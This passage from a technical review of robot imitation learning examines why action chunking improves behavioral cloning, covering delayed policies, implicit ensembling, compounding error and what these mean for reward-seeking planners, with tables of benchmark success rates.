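With 20 trials, a result of 90% is compatible with a true rate from 70% to 97%, so a single cell is weak evidence. The reversal between two and eight frames appears in both tasks. Policies that saw 12 frames fell back to 75% on both tasks when they took two actions per look.

Another way to replan often is to keep the old plan for as long as it still fits. *SegDiff* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts each new round of planning partly from the old plan. If the new observation pulls the result far from the old plan, the robot discards the old plan. Otherwise, it blends the two. Over ten simulated tasks, the method succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 54.4% for an ordinary diffusion policy. Cao and colleagues credit part of this gain to less compounding error. But their policy also predicts up to the next key moment, such as when the gripper closes,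 so the average doesn't show how much the replanning rule contributed.

### Old observations and hidden ensembles

Chunking bases most actions on an old observation and also commits the robot to a sequence of actions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects with *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step but base it on what the robot saw several steps earlier.

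The experiments used two benchmarks of simulated robot-arm tasks. Libero-90 has 90 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and the four Robomimic tasks have 200 each. The table gives success rates in per cent for the best chunk length or delay tried.

| Task | One action per look | Chunks | Delayed | Random delays | Chunks from five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
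| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy beat action chunking without committing to a sequence of actions. An old observation can help because human demonstrators react late. In the Libero data, the observation from ten steps (half a second) earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current observation did.

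Acting on old observations also limits compounding error. Ten steps ago, the robot had had less time to drift from the demonstrations, so a prediction based on its state then is more reliable. Lazzati and colleagues prove a version of this for smooth, deterministic systems. A policy that acts on the current state with a one-step error of $\epsilon$ can lose reward of order $2^H\epsilon$. With chunks of $k$ actions or a delay of $k$ steps, the loss is at most of order $(k+1)^{H/k}\epsilon$. For $k=10$, this lowers the growth factor per step from 2 to about 1.27. The theorem assumes that the policy can predict the demonstrator's later actions from the old observation with an error of at most $\epsilon$.

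Averaged over Robomimic's four tasks, delays recovered only 58% of what chunking gained over acting on the current observation at every step. Lazzati and colleagues trace the rest to what they call *implicit ensembling*. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the one before, and so on. The errors in these predictions differ somewhat, and a robot that carries out chunks uses all of the predictions in turn.

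To test this, they chose a delay between zero and nine steps at random before every action. The resulting policy never commits to a list of actions, yet it recovered 91% of chunking's gain on Robomimic and matched chunking on three tasks with a real arm. An ordinary ensemble of five separately trained policies averaged 79.0% on the four Robomimic tasks, against 67.6% for chunks from a single policy. An ensemble makes each prediction more accurate, so its advantage could come from smaller one-step errors as well as slower error growth.

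The results depend on how many actions the policy takes per second. Lazzati and colleagues ran most tests at 15 to 20. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, and treating every five actions as one improved the delayed policies considerably. People adjust their movements only two to ten times a second, so at high control rates neighbouring actions in a demonstration come from a single decision.

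### How much each study blames on compounding error

The studies disagree most about demonstrations in which actions depend on past observations. On Libero-90, Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between how much a task's demonstrations depended on the past and how much chunking helped. On several tasks, chunking clearly improved performance even though the current observation predicted the demonstrator's actions about as well as older observations did. They take this as a sign of compounding error.

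Data size accounts for some of the disagreement. On Libero, chunking beat replanning at every step by 39 points with 10 demonstrations per task, 31 with 25 and 20 with 50. The lead also shrinks with a large pretrained policy. On three sets of tasks, ten-action chunks beat single actions by 1 to 8 points for $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned on Libero, and by 33 to 38 points for policies that Lazzati and colleagues trained from scratch. The pretrained policy had seen far more data, which should reduce drift. But Lazzati and colleagues suspect that its fine-tuning data also had the pauses removed, which would support the memory explanation.

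No study measures what percentage of failures compounding error causes. The table lists the role each study gives compounding error in explaining why action chunking helps.

| Study | Demonstrations | Role of compounding error |
|---|---|---|
| *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* | 50 to 100, Markovian, Tool Hang | The main cause |
| *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* | 100, Markovian, table leg | Substantial |
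| *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* | 200 to 1,000, table leg | Small beside the demonstrator's memory |
| Lazzati and colleagues | 50 per task, human, Libero-90 | One of two causes, both of which delays address |
| Lazzati and colleagues | 200 per task, human, Robomimic | One of three causes, with memory and ensembling |

Researchers also disagree about long memory. Lazzati and colleagues say policies that see a long history usually perform very poorly because they need so much data. The long-context policies on the table-leg task worked best with 1,000 demonstrations of one task, twenty times as many as Libero provides per task.

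### Planners that search for reward

All of these policies copied a demonstrator, while a planner such as the Trajectory Transformer searches for actions with high reward. Part of the chunking theorem still applies to the planner. In the theorem, a chunk is the list of actions that a policy produces inside an imagined system, which is close to how the Trajectory Transformer generates a plan. If the imagined rollouts settle and the real robot settles by itself, long chunks should keep the robot stable even when the model is wrong.

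D4RL's hopper fails the second condition because it topples without control. The assumption that the policy changes smoothly with the state is also less plausible under search, because a tiny change in the state can switch the chosen plan when two plans have nearly equal predicted returns. Even a stable robot can get a low return, since the theorem bounds only imitation error.

The memory explanation applies to some offline datasets and not others. A single trained controller that acts on the current state produced the medium hopper data, so a planner has no hidden pauses to copy. The controllers behind the maze data track waypoints, so a planner with a short context could face the same ambiguity there as the table-leg policies. A search for reward can reject a pointless pause for its low predicted return, but it can still dither between options. In the kitchen task, a policy approached the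 light switch, veered off towards a knob and collided. A planner with noisy value estimates could switch in the same way between two equally good routes through a maze.

Executing more actions before replanning also harms a planner more than an imitation policy. The later actions in an imitation policy's chunk copy what a demonstrator did next, while a planner's later actions respond to states that its model predicted. If the planner executes eight actions before replanning, seven of them depend on predicted states, and errors in those states affect what the robot does.

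None of these experiments varied how many actions a planner that searches for reward executes before replanning. The case for replanning after every action rests instead on practice in reinforcement learning and in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly uses a model to optimise a plan. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* cites this practice from both fields.
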